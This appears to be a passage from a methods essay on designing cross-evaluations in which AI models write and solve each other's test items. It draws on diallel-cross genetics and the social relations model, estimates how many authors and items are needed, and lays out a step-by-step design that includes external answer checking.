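A total score can hide a model's tendency to favour certain answers. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, although on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from this tendency and removed that effect from the scores. One of the two models then fell from 396th to 814th place, and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

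Statistical correction doesn't necessarily improve a ranking. In a separate comparison of 17 models, Luo and colleagues scored the models' choices by option letter, corrected for letter preferences, and compared the result with a ranking based on the wording of the options. The correction lowered the rank correlation from 0.98 to 0.88, so the statistical adjustment did not reproduce the effect of changing how the test scores answers.

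In a cross-evaluation, one could colour the items on such a map by author. If each solver were close to the items it wrote, this would suggest an own-author advantage, while groups by topic or answer format would suggest another cause. But a map needs many solvers, and in *MathDuels* each item's position would depend on just eighteen right or wrong answers.

### Round-robin methods from plant breeding and psychology

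Plant breeders have worked with nearly the same table since 1942, when Sprague and Tatum introduced the diallel cross, according to *Dissecting the Genetic Architecture of Shoot Growth in Carrot*. In its full form, breeders cross each of several inbred lines with every other, in both directions, and measure the offspring. Onofri, Terzaroli and Russi (2020), in *Linear models for diallel crosses*, explain the usual terms:

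- General combining ability is what a line contributes to all its crosses.
- Specific combining ability is the extra that a particular pair produces, like an interaction.
- Reciprocal effects depend on which line served as mother and which as father.

The diagonal is for lines crossed with themselves. Breeders also often leave it empty, and some of their formulas are designed for that case.

They also split each line's effect into a part that stays the same in both roles and a part that changes sign when the roles swap. A duel between models that both solve and write items compares them on the part that changes sign. For each model, this is the average of its ability and the difficulty of its items, which is the composite rating in *MathDuels*.

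Two models that answer only each other's items can therefore be compared on the composite, but not as solvers or as authors. Swapping the roles of A and B changes the log-odds by 0.98, twice the difference in their composites, so A leads by 0.49 logits, or about 85 rating points. The comparison assumes that neither model has an unusual affinity for the other's items.

Psychologists use the social relations model to analyze ratings that members of a group give one another. The model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the person rating, an effect of the person rated, and a relationship effect for that pair (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026, *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*).

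The model also includes two correlations that would be useful in cross-evaluations. The first is between the two effects of the same person, which in a matrix is the correlation between solving well and writing hard items, without the random error that lowers the plain correlation in *MathDuels*. The second measures whether B tends to do unusually well on A's items when A does unusually well on B's. A positive correlation here would suggest shared topics or training data.

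In an example about who asks whom for advice, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) reports correlations of 0.42 and 0.64. The first means that people who sought a lot of advice also tended to give it, and the second means that unusually close ties were usually mutual.

Researchers in both fields warn against estimating spreads from small tables. Nestler and colleagues' method did well in simulations except when the groups were few and small, such as 15 groups of five. A cross-evaluation normally has just one group. Onofri and colleagues report that such estimates can have very large errors even with eight parent lines.

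A matrix of five models has eleven spare cells, too few to estimate the interaction spread precisely. Even with unlimited items in every cell, a measured spread of 0.3 logits would be consistent with a true spread of about 0.2 to 0.5. With so few models, it is safer to estimate each ability and author effect separately than to treat the models as a sample from a wider population.

### More authors or more items

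Suppose the experimenters can afford 500 items, and two solvers answer all of them with a success rate of about 70%. If the interaction has a spread of 0.3 logits, the squared standard error of the difference in ability is

2 × [ 0.3² / number of authors + 1 / (number of items × 0.7 × 0.3) ]

The first part comes from which authors took part and the second from luck on the items. (The formula treats the items as equally hard and the authors as independent.)

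| Authors | Items per author | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.19 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.17 |

With five authors, doubling the number of items barely reduces the standard error, and even unlimited items would only match ten authors with 500 items. The first row describes a benchmark written by a single model. Calculating its standard error from the items alone would give 0.14, less than a third of the actual value.

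The spread of 0.3 is an assumption, and the number of authors would matter less if the interaction were much smaller. But Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on AI agents, where the scarce resource was scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by no more than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on a web-browsing test. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

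Using many authors with few items each makes the estimate in each cell less precise. A cell with 25 items at 70% success has a standard error of 0.44 logits, twice that of a cell with 100. Twenty authors are better for ranking solvers, but measuring one model's advantage on its own items requires more items from that model. Five versions of GPT don't count as five independent authors if they tend to write the same kinds of items.

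Near-duplicate items reduce the effective size of a test. Kohli's formula for the number of independent votes on a panel also applies to test items, which take the place of judges. If 500 items come in groups of five, and the gap between the two solvers correlates at 0.5 within each group, then each group counts as 1.67 independent items and the whole test as 167. The standard error with twenty authors rises from 0.17 to 0.26, which cancels the gain from having more authors. Truong and colleagues removed duplicate questions before fitting their model. Near-duplicate solvers cause a similar problem, and Land and Bikel kept only models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8.

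The error bars should also allow for this clustering. A simple way is to calculate the gap between the two solvers separately for each author and base the error bars on how much those gaps vary. This covers both interactions and recycled templates, since an author's near-duplicates all fall in the same cluster. The interval is wider when there are few authors. With five, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, or 0.65 logits in the example. With twenty, it extends 2.09 standard errors, or 0.35 logits.

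### A design, step by step

Suppose twenty models write 25 items each and all of them answer all 500, which takes 10,000 answers.

Experimenters should fix a list of topics before any model writes items, and have every author write the same number on each topic. Like the quota in *MathDuels*, this prevents rows that cover only one topic. It takes almost no extra effort, but the test then no longer measures how well a model chooses what to ask, and it doesn't remove an author's habits within a topic.

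A different model, picked at random, then rewords each item. This cross-paraphrase is meant to reduce the effect of familiarity with the author's style, and it takes 500 extra calls. Its benefit is probably small, since *Silencer* found that rewording alone hardly lowered the advantage models have on their own items, so it's the first step to drop if money is short. Rewording can accidentally change an item's meaning, so it has to come before anyone checks the answers.

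People or programs outside the matrix should do the checking. This addresses wrong answer keys, the largest cause of the advantage in *Silencer*, and stops authors from gaining credit for broken items. For problems that a program can't check, this step takes by far the most time. At half an hour per item, 500 items take 250 hours.

A trial run can reduce the work by showing which items have answers from the solvers that differ from the key. People then check all of those items and a random sample of the rest, because a mistake that every model shares causes no disagreement. If all the items in a sample of 60 are correct, up to about 5% of the unchecked items could still be wrong.

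Once the set of items is final, every solver answers it again in fresh conversations. Only these answers count, so luck in the trial run doesn't affect the scores. This requires another 10,000 answers. Adding 100 anchor items to the same run requires 2,000 more and makes the results comparable with later matrices. Fresh runs remove only the effect of luck, so contestants' failures should still not decide which items stay in.

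The experimenters should then publish every cell, including the diagonal, along with the number of each author's items that the checks removed and whether each solver got each item right. Readers can then fit the regression themselves, cluster the standard errors by author, and see whether one unusual cell decides the ranking. Publishing these results takes very little work. Future models may train on the items if their text is published, but the results are just as useful if the items are identified only by number.
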